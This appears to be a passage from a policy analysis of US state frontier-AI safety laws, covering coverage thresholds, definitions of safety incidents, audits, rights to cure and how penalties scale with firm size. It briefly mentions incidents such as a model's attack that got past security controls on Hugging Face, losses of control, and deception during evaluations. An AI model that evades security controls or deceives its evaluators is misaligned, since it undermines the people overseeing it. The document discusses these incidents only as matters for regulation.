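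Amodei's point about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that buy access to Anthropic's models are mostly not its competitors. Its potential rivals are laboratories that train their own frontier models, including young ones with a lot of investment and little revenue, and Amodei does not explain in his reply why Anthropic would want to protect them. SB 53 does give those with little revenue lighter duties. The federal draft that Sacks criticised would be harder to reconcile with Amodei's reply if it applied its full duties at 10^25 operations without a revenue threshold.

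Large laboratories may also benefit when a state writes their existing practices into law. Crowell & Moring reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. OpenAI already had a safety framework and staff to run its tests, while a company that reaches $500 million in revenue in 2028 will have to write a framework, hire testing staff and find an auditor at the same time. This advantage does not depend on why a laboratory supports a bill, and it would grow if states added more expensive duties, such as the state-assigned evaluators in California's AB 1. The current disclosure duties are cheap enough that they are unlikely to determine which laboratories survive.

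## Ways to make the definitions clearer

Legislators and state offices can make these laws clearer in several ways, but clarity isn't all they want from a definition. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) propose four tests. A definition should track the risk that the law aims to reduce, be hard to evade, let companies predict whether it applies to them, and stay accurate or be easy to update as technology changes. The draft was an early version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. The four tests were written for coverage thresholds, but they also work for a definition of a safety incident.

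### Numerical thresholds and who can change them

The 10^26 threshold is very clear. Weil and colleagues point out that developers' use of computing power often differs by orders of magnitude, so most companies know at once which side of the threshold they are on. Its weakness is inflexibility, because a fixed figure goes out of date as training methods improve.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and to recommend whether to update them, by January 1, 2027, and every year after. The department must consider how early a company can tell whether a definition covers it, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

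The final bill lets the department recommend legislation but not make its own rules on scope, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. An earlier version let the attorney general adjust the bill's scope, as Wiener explained in a statement printed in a California Legislature analysis. The final version gives companies more warning, since the threshold can change only after a public vote in the legislature, but it is slow. If the department recommended a change on January 1, 2027, and legislators passed it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028.

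The review also leaves out "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", the terms that have caused the most trouble. The three terms on the department's list were already among the clearest in the law.

Weil and colleagues warn that a law will stop working if its thresholds can't be updated. They say SB 1047's final draft allowed updates only for inflation, but that appears to be a mistake. In the California Legislature's final text, the $100 million cost condition could change only with inflation, while a state agency would have set the compute thresholds by regulation from 2027.

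Delegating that power has risks. An agency might change the threshold without much warning, extend the law to companies that legislators never meant to cover, or lack the expertise to choose a sensible figure. Weil and colleagues suggest fixed review dates, public comment and a purpose clause that limits what later updates can do. One of their examples would confine updates mainly to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain". An agency bound by that clause might be able to lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, but it could hardly lower it to 10^22 to reach start-ups that fine-tune other companies' models, so the clause would probably reassure a small firm more than the threshold itself.

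### Regulations from New York's new office

New York gave an agency more power than California did. The office that the 2026 amendment created in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, which, unlike informal guidance, bind companies. It could probably use them to settle whether abandoned training runs count toward 10^26 operations, or what baseline a developer should use when judging whether catastrophic risk has "materially increased".

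It does not appear to have done either yet. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office, known as DIGIT, has opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by January 1, 2027. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) said in September that developers would have to register and follow the guidelines "come November". That seems to confuse the opening of registration with the date the law's duties begin, also January 1, 2027.

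New York's AI oversight office is still small. It got its first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul also said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York had all left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, so such a regulation would bring it back. One reason companies are nervous about delegation is that an agency asked to clarify their duties may add new ones like this.

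New York's interpretations of its definitions could still help companies in other states, because California and Illinois use nearly the same words. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials who had read about the same incidents would find it easier to agree on which ones the law covers.

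### Lists of events

A closed list replaces a general phrase with named events, and a company has to report only those events. The enacted laws use such a list, with four categories of incident. The drawback is that a list can leave incidents out, as happened when California officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell outside all four categories.

The problem was more with the items on the list than with the use of a list. A list can include early warnings if engineers can observe them. For example, a statute could require a report whenever a frontier model, without instructions from its developer, gets past a security control on a computer system that the developer has no permission to use. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but the earlier examples of a deleted folder, a broken weapons filter and a published prompt would not. A company could usually tell from its logs and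 contracts whether an incident qualified, without estimating the probability of a disaster.

Some cases would still be unclear. If an agent guesses that a test account's password is "password", a lawyer could argue either way about whether it got past a security control. The list would also leave out events that legislators hadn't thought of. Legislators could let an agency add items by regulation, but companies would then have to watch for changes.

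### Compliance through another standard

A statute can also let a company comply by following a different, more detailed text, as SB 53 does for incident reports. MultiState explains that California's Office of Emergency Services can accept federal laws, regulations or guidance in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal ones are as strict, and a developer can declare that it will follow those instead.

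This would save a developer from learning two definitions of the same incident, but Congress has not yet enacted a reporting law that the office could accept. A federal law might also be unclear. The House's draft FRONTIER Act, for example, does not define "loss of control."

Technical standards could clarify duties that depend on judgment, such as testing. Until formal standards are ready, the European Union's AI Act lets developers of the largest models rely on an official code of practice to show that they comply. A state could presume that a developer's testing was adequate if it followed a named standard. A start-up approaching the frontier would gain the most, because it could follow a published procedure instead of paying lawyers to guess what testing is adequate. The procedure might still be expensive, and it could suit large laboratories better if their engineers wrote it.

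A company could also fully comply with an outdated standard while its model did something the standard didn't cover. Weil and colleagues call safe harbors from ordinary injury lawsuits "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. A safe harbor limited to the state's civil penalties would be less risky, since victims could still sue. California may prefer to set the standards itself. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a press release from the Governor of California dated November 18, 2026, recommends that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.

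### Auditors as interpreters

When the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outside auditors will have to interpret the wording of each company's framework. If a framework promises "appropriate expert testing", the auditor must judge whether one afternoon of testing by one biologist is enough. Because there are so few frontier developers, the same auditor will probably face that question at several of them, and its answers could become a working standard long before a court rules on the phrase.

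Legislators have struggled to agree on audits. RAISE dropped its audit requirement, and CSIS notes that SB 53 gained one in July 2025 and later lost it. California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they use outside evaluators, as would a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would make outside evaluation compulsory, as Illinois has.

An auditor's interpretation of a definition does not bind a court, and a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. California passed two laws in 2026 that could help. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 creates a process for certifying independent verification organisations, which the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes as having enough technical expertise to review models and recommend ways to reduce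 the risks they find. These laws make it more likely that whoever interprets the definitions is competent and has no reason to favour the company, although neither law removes an ambiguity by itself.

Audits allow flexibility because auditors can expect more as testing improves. They are less useful to a company that wants certainty before it acts, because it may not learn what "appropriate" means until it fails its first audit.

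### Official advice

Guidance is the cheapest technique, but some kinds help much more than others. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta has issued public advisories reminding technology companies that existing laws apply to AI. A company that already knows this learns little from the reminder. It would learn much more from an advisory opinion, which is a written answer to a question about its own facts.

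California's 2018 consumer privacy law originally let any business ask the attorney general how to comply. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general and now governor-elect, objected that his office would have to give free legal advice to companies it might later need to sue. The workload was a serious problem because the law covered a huge number of businesses. It would be much less of a problem under a frontier AI law that covers about eight, but the conflict of interest would remain.

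The Office of Emergency Services gave something close to an advisory opinion when it told legislators that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold. But in December, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's web page about her new bill, still called it "unclear" whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold. A written opinion explaining which part of the definition the attack had failed to meet would have been more useful to other developers.

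It also matters which office gives the advice. In New York, DIGIT oversees incident reports, but only the attorney general, who now has a separate AI enforcement unit, can sue a company for failing to file one. Informal advice from DIGIT might not stop the attorney general from reading the law differently. A statute could solve this by protecting any company that follows written advice in good faith.

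### Coverage by research spending

Revenue is a clear measure, but it misses a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any customers. The Massachusetts bill and Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal therefore count research spending as well as revenue. In an earlier proposal that influenced SB 53, Anthropic suggested thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in research and development or capital spending.

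Bauer-Kahan's bill in California, AB 1, uses a much lower spending figure. Her page describes large frontier developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the bill would also lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations.

The table shows how these tests apply to the laboratory from the earlier example and to two companies that each train a single smaller model. The laboratory's assumed research spending is $350 million a year, including its $150 million training run.

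| | Laboratory | Bank | Young start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $5 billion | $1 million |
| Annual spending on frontier research | $350 million | $20 million | $18 million |
| Operations used in training | 1.5×10^26 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.2×10^25 |
| The three enacted laws | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 operations, with the current revenue test | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer |
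| AB 1 | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The level of a spending threshold matters as much as the decision to have one. AB 1 would move the laboratory into the upper tier, but Anthropic's older figures would leave it out, because its spending of $350 million is well below their $1 billion threshold.

The spending test probably tracks risk better than revenue does. A laboratory that spends $350 million on frontier research is more likely to produce a dangerous model than a bank that trains one small model for its own use. Spending is also a fair guide to what a young laboratory can afford. A $5 million compliance programme would take 12.5 percent of this laboratory's revenue but only 1.4 percent of its research budget. The test would be harder on a company that had just spent almost all its money.

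Spending is less clear than revenue. Accounting rules already define research and development in general, but a company that makes chips, phones and AI models would have to decide which costs belong to frontier AI. Cloud credits are also hard to value. If a cloud company gives a laboratory credits with a list price of $120 million in exchange for shares, and the same computing would cost $70 million under a normal long-term contract, whether the laboratory crosses the $100 million line depends on which price is used. SB 1047's cost test raised much the same difficulty. A laboratory could also try to stay under the line by spreading one training run over two calendar years, although this would work only if it spent little on anything else.

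### When clarity makes evasion easier

When a definition is precise, companies can also see how to avoid falling under it. Legislators usually respond by adding a clause to prevent such avoidance, and that clause tends to be vaguer than the definition.

| Clear rule | How a company could get round it | Clause that prevents this | Doubt that the clause creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Stop below the line, then improve the model in later rounds | Later modifications count toward the total | Which modifications are "material" |
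| More than 10^26 operations | Distil a large model into a small one | RAISE's 2025 clause on distillation | Which small models have "similar or equivalent capabilities" |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Move the AI work to a company with no sales | Affiliates' revenue counts | Whether a large minority investor has control |
| No report of deception during an evaluation | Call any risky use of a model an evaluation | The exemption covers only behavior the evaluation was "designed to elicit" | What the evaluation was designed to do |

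New York made its definition clearer but easier to evade when it removed the distillation clause. Weil and colleagues think the right choice between clarity and preventing evasion depends on the duty. If a developer has already published a report on a large model, a second report on a very similar small one may add only paperwork. A rule against releasing dangerous models has to cover distilled copies, or it will achieve little. The 2025 bill used one definition of a frontier model for both kinds of duty, so it could not cover distilled models under one and exempt them from the other.

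These extra clauses cause less uncertainty than their wording suggests, because most of them matter only to companies near a threshold. No reasonable reading of "material" would affect a start-up that uses 4×10^22 operations. A legislature can reduce the uncertainty further by requiring proof that a company intended to avoid the law, as the A print of RAISE did for affiliates. This protects companies that cross a threshold by accident, but the state must then prove intent, so more companies that deliberately evade the law will escape it.

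### What AB 1 and SB 27 would change

AB 1's definitions mostly track risk more closely at the expense of some clarity. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill but expects its technical faults to need fixing, describes it as a tougher SB 53 that adds "recursive self-improvement" to the catastrophic risks. The governor's office uses that term for a model that can design its own successor without human input. The term will be hard to apply when a person is involved but does very little, as is the case with "no meaningful human intervention" in the existing definition of catastrophic risk.

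The bill would also widen the incident definition to include losses of control like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, compared with 15 days and 24 hours now. Shorter deadlines make careful wording more important, because a company with 15 days can ask outside lawyers whether an episode is reportable, while a company with one day will probably report anything doubtful. Since some of AB 1's requirements apply to every frontier developer, and the threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, firms such as the young start-up in the table could have to decide what to report for the first time.

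SB 27, by State Senator Josh Becker, depends on a different distinction, between safety research and work that advances a developer's models. White reports that developers would have to publish monthly figures showing how they divide computing resources between the two, and that independent evaluators would check the figures. According to Mowshowitz, the bill also includes proportional limits on computing for AI research and development, and minimum spending on safety and security.

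Much research makes a model both safer and easier to sell, such as training it to follow instructions more reliably. Suppose the minimum were 20 percent, and a developer spent 12 percent of its budget on work that was clearly about safety and another 10 percent on mixed work. The developer would meet the minimum only if the mixed work counted. An evaluator can confirm how many chip-hours a project used, but that doesn't determine which category the project belongs in. Becker's bill will need a rule for mixed projects, or the evaluators will have to make one themselves.

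Congress could override much of this state legislation. Newsweek reports that a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced it when the California bills appeared.

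## Ways to fit penalties to the size of the firm

Companies will sometimes break even clearly worded laws, and the same fine will hurt some of them much more than others. Legislators can adjust penalties in at least eight ways, and most laws combine several.

| Option | Possible wording | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption below a line | This act applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, in part | All the duties begin at once at the line |
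| Lighter duties below the line | Every frontier developer must report incidents; a large one must also publish a framework | The three enacted laws | The lighter duties carry no fine under those laws |
| Share of revenue | Up to 1 percent of annual revenue | The EU's AI Act | Too small for a rich laboratory with few sales |
| Share of training cost | Up to 10 percent of the cost of computing power | SB 1047 | Somebody has to price the computing power |
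| Grading by severity, knowledge or repetition | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation | New York and Illinois | Judges still decide what is severe |
| Right to cure | No penalty if the developer corrects the fault within 30 days of notice | Virginia's privacy law | A company can wait until the state notices |
| Limit on counting | Violations with a single cause count as one | The GDPR | Further violations may cost nothing |
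| Time to comply | The duty begins 90 days after a developer first qualifies | The Illinois audit | A dangerous model may come out in the meantime |

### Revenue lines and time to comply

An exemption protects small firms most completely, since it spares them both compliance costs and fines. Anthropic's proposed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) takes this approach. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web, Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta exceed these thresholds.

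The state laws still impose some duties on smaller frontier developers but set no fine for violating them. A legislature could add a small fine, say up to $50,000 for concealing an incident, which would pose little danger to a company that can pay for 10^26 computing operations.

A size threshold can also combine several measures. Under the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, a company would have to meet at least two tests from a list to cross the threshold. The list includes a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than $500 million in revenue from AI products. The earlier laboratory with $2 billion from investors meets the fundraising test but not the tests for research spending and revenue, so its status could depend on its valuation. Valuation is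 a fair sign of how much money the laboratory could raise to pay a fine, but a private company's valuation can change suddenly with a new investment round, and two honest valuers may disagree about it.

Firms that cross a size threshold also need time to prepare. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. A company whose revenue passes $500 million during 2028 would become a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin about April 1. It would get no such delay for its safety framework.

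All three laws give companies some warning, because the threshold is based on revenue in the preceding calendar year. A company that passes $500 million in March has nine months to prepare, while one that passes it on December 30 has two days. The EU's general definition of small and medium-sized firms allows a longer delay, since a company loses that status only after exceeding the limits for two years in a row. That delay suits slow-growing firms better than AI developers. Under the same rule, a laboratory that doubled its revenue every year could take in $600 million in one year and $1.2 billion in the next before the heavier duties began.

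### The right to cure

In June 2025, Clark worried that New York might act against a company over a deficient safety plan before the company could correct it. The following month, Anthropic proposed a transparency framework that would have addressed this by giving companies 30 days to correct a violation before penalties took effect, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*.

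The argument for sending a letter before suing is strongest when a duty is unclear. If a company and the attorney general honestly disagree about what a document must contain, a letter can get it corrected within weeks, while a lawsuit might take years. Smaller firms benefit most because they have fewer lawyers to catch a mistake and less money to pay for one.

Bores thought that combining enforcement by the attorney general with a right to cure would be toothless, could make enforcement uneven, and was a bad idea when the stakes were so high. A simple calculation supports his first point. Suppose a duty costs $5 million to meet, and the state notices one violation in four. If the fine is $30 million and there is no right to cure, ignoring the duty costs $7.5 million on average, so it is cheaper to comply. With a right to cure, a company that ignores the duty pays only if the state notices,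 and then it pays only the $5 million to comply, so ignoring the duty costs $1.25 million on average.

Enforcement could also be uneven. A company could safely ignore the law until it received a warning letter, and an attorney general with a small staff would have to choose which companies to warn.

Some violations also can't be usefully cured. A developer can add a missing list of languages to a report, but it can't do pre-release testing on a model it has already released. A 30-day cure period for incident reports would be ten times as long as New York's 72-hour deadline, and it would start only after the state had learned about the incident from somebody else.

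State privacy laws provide the best evidence on how cure periods work in practice. California's 2018 consumer privacy law gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation after notice from the attorney general. In July 2021, after a year of enforcement, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that 75 percent of the businesses that had received a notice had complied within 30 days. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation. This supports Clark, because most firms fixed the problem after being notified. But nobody knows how many other businesses were putting off compliance until they got a notice and never got one, so the figures don't refute Bores.

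The right to cure did not prevent all enforcement. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, paid $1.2 million in August 2022 to settle claims that it had sold customers' data without telling them and had failed to fix the problem within 30 days. Texas's privacy law has a permanent 30-day cure period, but the state's attorney general still sued the insurer Allstate under it in January 2025.

Several states treated the right to cure violations as temporary. California voters approved a ballot measure in 2020 that ended the automatic right in 2023. Colorado and Connecticut at first gave businesses 60 days to cure, but both let the guarantee lapse at the start of 2025. Virginia kept its right permanently. Connecticut's attorney general may still offer a chance to cure, and the law lists factors to consider, including the size of the business, the risk to the public, and whether human or technical error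 probably caused the violation. That is close to what a small AI developer would want, although the attorney general decides whether to offer it.

The privacy laws cover thousands of businesses, many of which had probably never read them. The few frontier developers all know about the state AI laws, so ignorance is a poor reason to give them a second chance. A better reason is that they may honestly misread the laws, because courts have not yet interpreted the key terms. This favours a right to cure that covers only documents and ends when a company repeats the same fault.

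Another option is a small daily fine, like the $1,000 a day that Illinois can charge for a missing disclosure statement or, as Morrison Foerster notes, an unpaid fee. A company that fixed its mistake in a week would pay $7,000, which would not threaten any frontier developer, but the total would grow with each day of delay.

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer seemed to be asking for a right to cure, since the enforcement provisions in its new framework don't include one. One remedy Anthropic suggests would bar a developer from releasing further models until it corrected its violations. Correcting them would then end a sanction that had already begun, instead of preventing one.

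### Fines that grow with the company

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let a government agency seek civil penalties when a developer fails to carry out required evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the developer's global annual revenue. Anthropic does not suggest a percentage of revenue, so a legislature would have to choose one, and the fines could be mild or severe depending on its choice.

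The list of three failures leaves out a company's failure to follow its own framework, which California already penalises. Developers would still have to certify every year that they had followed it, and could owe a penalty for a material misrepresentation. A company that broke its framework and admitted it might therefore pay nothing under these provisions. This would encourage honesty but weaken the promises in the framework.

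The proposal uses a company's revenue from AI to decide whether to cover it, but its global revenue to set the fine. Suppose a conglomerate earns $600 million from AI and $400 billion in total. If the rate were 1 percent, its maximum fine would be $4 billion, more than six times its AI revenue. This makes more sense if the aim is to get the parent company's attention than if the fine is supposed to reflect how much the company gained by breaking the law.

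A very large fine for a late report could also violate the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government take $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to report that he was taking it abroad. The money was lawfully his, and the court thought the forfeiture grossly out of proportion to a reporting offence. That was a criminal case, but California's Supreme Court applied the same principle to civil penalties in a 2005 tobacco case and considered the defendant's ability to pay as one factor. Small developers therefore already have some constitutional protection in California, even though SB 53 doesn't mention ability to pay.

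Limiting fines to a percentage of revenue can fail to protect small firms if the law also allows a larger fixed amount. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €50 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, or 30 percent of its revenue. For many other violations of the act, the maximum for small and medium-sized firms is the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is lower.

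Training cost is a better guide than revenue to what a young laboratory can pay, but it sets too low a cap for a very large company. The earlier laboratory has $40 million in revenue and a $150 million training run. Without an exemption, a cap of 1 percent of revenue would limit its fine to $400,000, while SB 1047's cap of 10 percent of training cost would have allowed $15 million. For the company with $80 billion in revenue and a $500 million run, the revenue cap would be $800 million and the training-cost cap only $50 million.

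### Three companies under three caps

The next table compares a flat cap of $1 million, a cap of 1 percent of revenue, and a cap of 1 percent of revenue above $500 million. It assumes that all three companies have trained a frontier model and that the states keep their rule against fining developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

| Annual revenue | Flat $1 million | 1% of all revenue | 1% of revenue above $500 million |
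|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | No fine | No fine | No fine |
| $600 million | $1 million (0.17%) | $6 million (1%) | $1 million (0.17%) |
| $50 billion | $1 million (0.002%) | $500 million (1%) | $495 million (0.99%) |
| Jump in the cap at $500 million | $1 million | $5 million | None |

Charging the percentage only on revenue above the threshold removes the jump and still deters the largest company. The company with $600 million in revenue would face the same maximum penalty as it does in California today. Companies between $500 million and $600 million would face a lower maximum, and larger ones a higher maximum.

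Under a cap of 1 percent of all revenue, the jump is five times as large as under the flat cap. A legislature could remove that jump by dropping the exemption, but then the company with $100 million in revenue would face a fine of up to $1 million.

The difference is large for the biggest firms. In the earlier example, a company with $50 billion in revenue gained about $19 million in sales by skipping two weeks of testing. With a flat cap of $1 million, skipping the tests would be profitable even if the state always noticed. With a cap of $495 million, a 4 percent chance of the maximum fine would outweigh the gain. Judges seldom impose the maximum, but a roughly 40 percent chance of a fine one-tenth as large would also outweigh the gain.

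The penalty cap is too low for companies just above the $500 million threshold. A company with $501 million in revenue would face a maximum of $10,000, even for hiding an incident in which somebody died. For skipped tests, this problem affects only a narrow range of companies. If a two-week delay costs every company the same share of its sales as in the example, the cap exceeds the gain from skipping tests once revenue passes about $520 million. Adding a small fixed amount to the percentage would fix the remaining cases, but the cap would then jump slightly at the threshold.

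None of these caps allows for thin profit margins. The wholesaler with $600 million in sales and $12 million in profit would lose half a year's profit under a cap of 1 percent of all revenue. All three caps also spare the well-funded laboratory, because its revenue is below the line. The heavier duties would still begin at $500 million, so any reason a company has to stay below that threshold would remain.

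### Grading fines and counting violations

The enacted laws set higher fines for more severe violations, and two also do so for repeat violations, but none generally sets a lower maximum for honest mistakes. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) came close to this distinction by recommending a ban on lying about compliance, which would focus enforcement on "purposeful misconduct". California's children's privacy law makes the distinction explicitly, with a maximum fine three times as high for intentional violations as for negligent ones.

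Grading penalties by what a firm knew could work against small firms, even though it seems lenient toward them. The founder of a laboratory with 12 employees probably knows about every failed test, but in a company with 10,000, an engineer may know about a failed test when the person who signs the report does not. The state would therefore find it easier to prove knowledge against the smaller firm, unless the statute counted what any responsible employee knew as the firm's knowledge.

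Penalties for repeat violations tend to affect developers that release many models more, since a company that releases 20 models a year has 20 chances to leave something out of a report. A legislature could count a violation as a repeat only if it comes after a court has penalised the company for the same kind of fault, so that the company has had a clear warning.

Limiting how many violations can be fined separately would help firms just above the revenue threshold, for whom several fines could add up to a large share of revenue. Under the GDPR, when a company breaks several provisions through the same or linked uses of data, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. One fine seems fair if a faulty template leaves the same item out of six reports. But if a company knowingly skips testing for six models, the same limit would mean that five of the violations add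 nothing to the fine. Legislators could avoid this by applying the limit only to violations that occur before the developer learns of the fault.

### California's new bills and New York's fee

Mowshowitz's outline shows that California's AB 1 and SB 27 each contain a section on penalties. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of AB 1 gives no amounts and focuses on other powers, such as emergency orders that could suspend a model.

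A suspension costs a larger company more, so a law needs no formula to scale the penalty. Stopping all sales would cost a company with $50 billion in annual revenue about $137 million a day, and a company with $600 million about $1.6 million. In practice, a suspension would often hurt the smaller company more, because it may sell only one model, while the larger company could keep selling its other products.

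AB 1's upper tier depends on research spending, so a fine based on revenue would fit it badly. The laboratory with $350 million in research spending and $40 million in revenue would have the heaviest duties, but its maximum fine at 1 percent of revenue would be $400,000, or zero if the percentage applied only above $500 million in revenue. Basing the cap on the greater of revenue and research spending would raise it to $3.5 million.

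SB 27 would spare small firms in a different way. Its author, Josh Becker, said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). He did not name them, and the cost of the independent evaluations is still undecided. A limit of five would keep start-ups out, but a company in sixth place could come under the law because a rival slowed down, which it could not predict from its own figures. Mowshowitz expects critics to say the bills favour the big laboratories, but argues that the bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because the meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories.

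New York's fee raises the same question of size for companies that obey the law. The fee goes toward the operating expenses of the office that supervises them, as Cooley explains. There is no formula yet for dividing it among the companies, so the Department of Financial Services will probably have to choose one. Suppose the eight companies in the earlier example have combined revenue of $400 billion and split the $4 million by revenue instead of equally. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay $6,000 instead of $500,000, while one with $50 billion would still pay $500,000.

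Dividing the cost by revenue is easier on the smaller companies. The department already charges insurers roughly in proportion to their premiums, so the method would be familiar. A conglomerate could object that most of its revenue has nothing to do with AI, and that supervising a small developer may take as much work as supervising a large one.

### A sample clause

The following clause is an illustration and does not come from any bill. It combines a closed list of violations with graded fines and a right to cure paperwork faults.

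> The attorney general may seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer only for (a) leaving a required item out of a document, or failing to send the state a copy; (b) failing to publish a frontier AI framework; (c) failing to report a critical safety incident on time; (d) making a false statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was made reasonably and in good faith; or (e) failing to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $50,000 for a violation of (a). For any other violation, it is $200,000 plus 1 percent of the developer's gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The maximum doubles if a court has penalised the developer for the same kind of violation within the past three years. In setting the amount, the court must consider the severity of the violation, what the developer knew, and its ability to pay. Violations with a single cause count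 as one until the developer learns of that cause. The attorney general may not seek a penalty under (a) if the developer corrects the fault within 30 days of written notice, unless the developer already knew of the fault or has repeated it within two years.

A developer that forgot to list a model's languages would have 30 days to add them without penalty. The maximum penalty for failing to report a death would be $1.2 million for a company with $600 million in revenue and about $495 million for one with $50 billion.

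The largest developers would object most to those maximums. If one of them knowingly released six models without the tests it had promised, each release would count separately, and the penalties could total almost $3 billion. They could also complain that "severity" is still undefined and that clause 1(e) still gives them a reason to write vague frameworks. Trade groups that oppose sorting developers by size would oppose this clause too.

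Supporters of stronger laws would probably say that the cure period lets a company submit a careless document and wait for the state to find the gaps. The attorney general could remove the right to cure only by proving what the developer knew. Supporters could add that the closed list contains no penalty for releasing a dangerous model, and that a laboratory with $2 billion in the bank and few customers still could not be fined.
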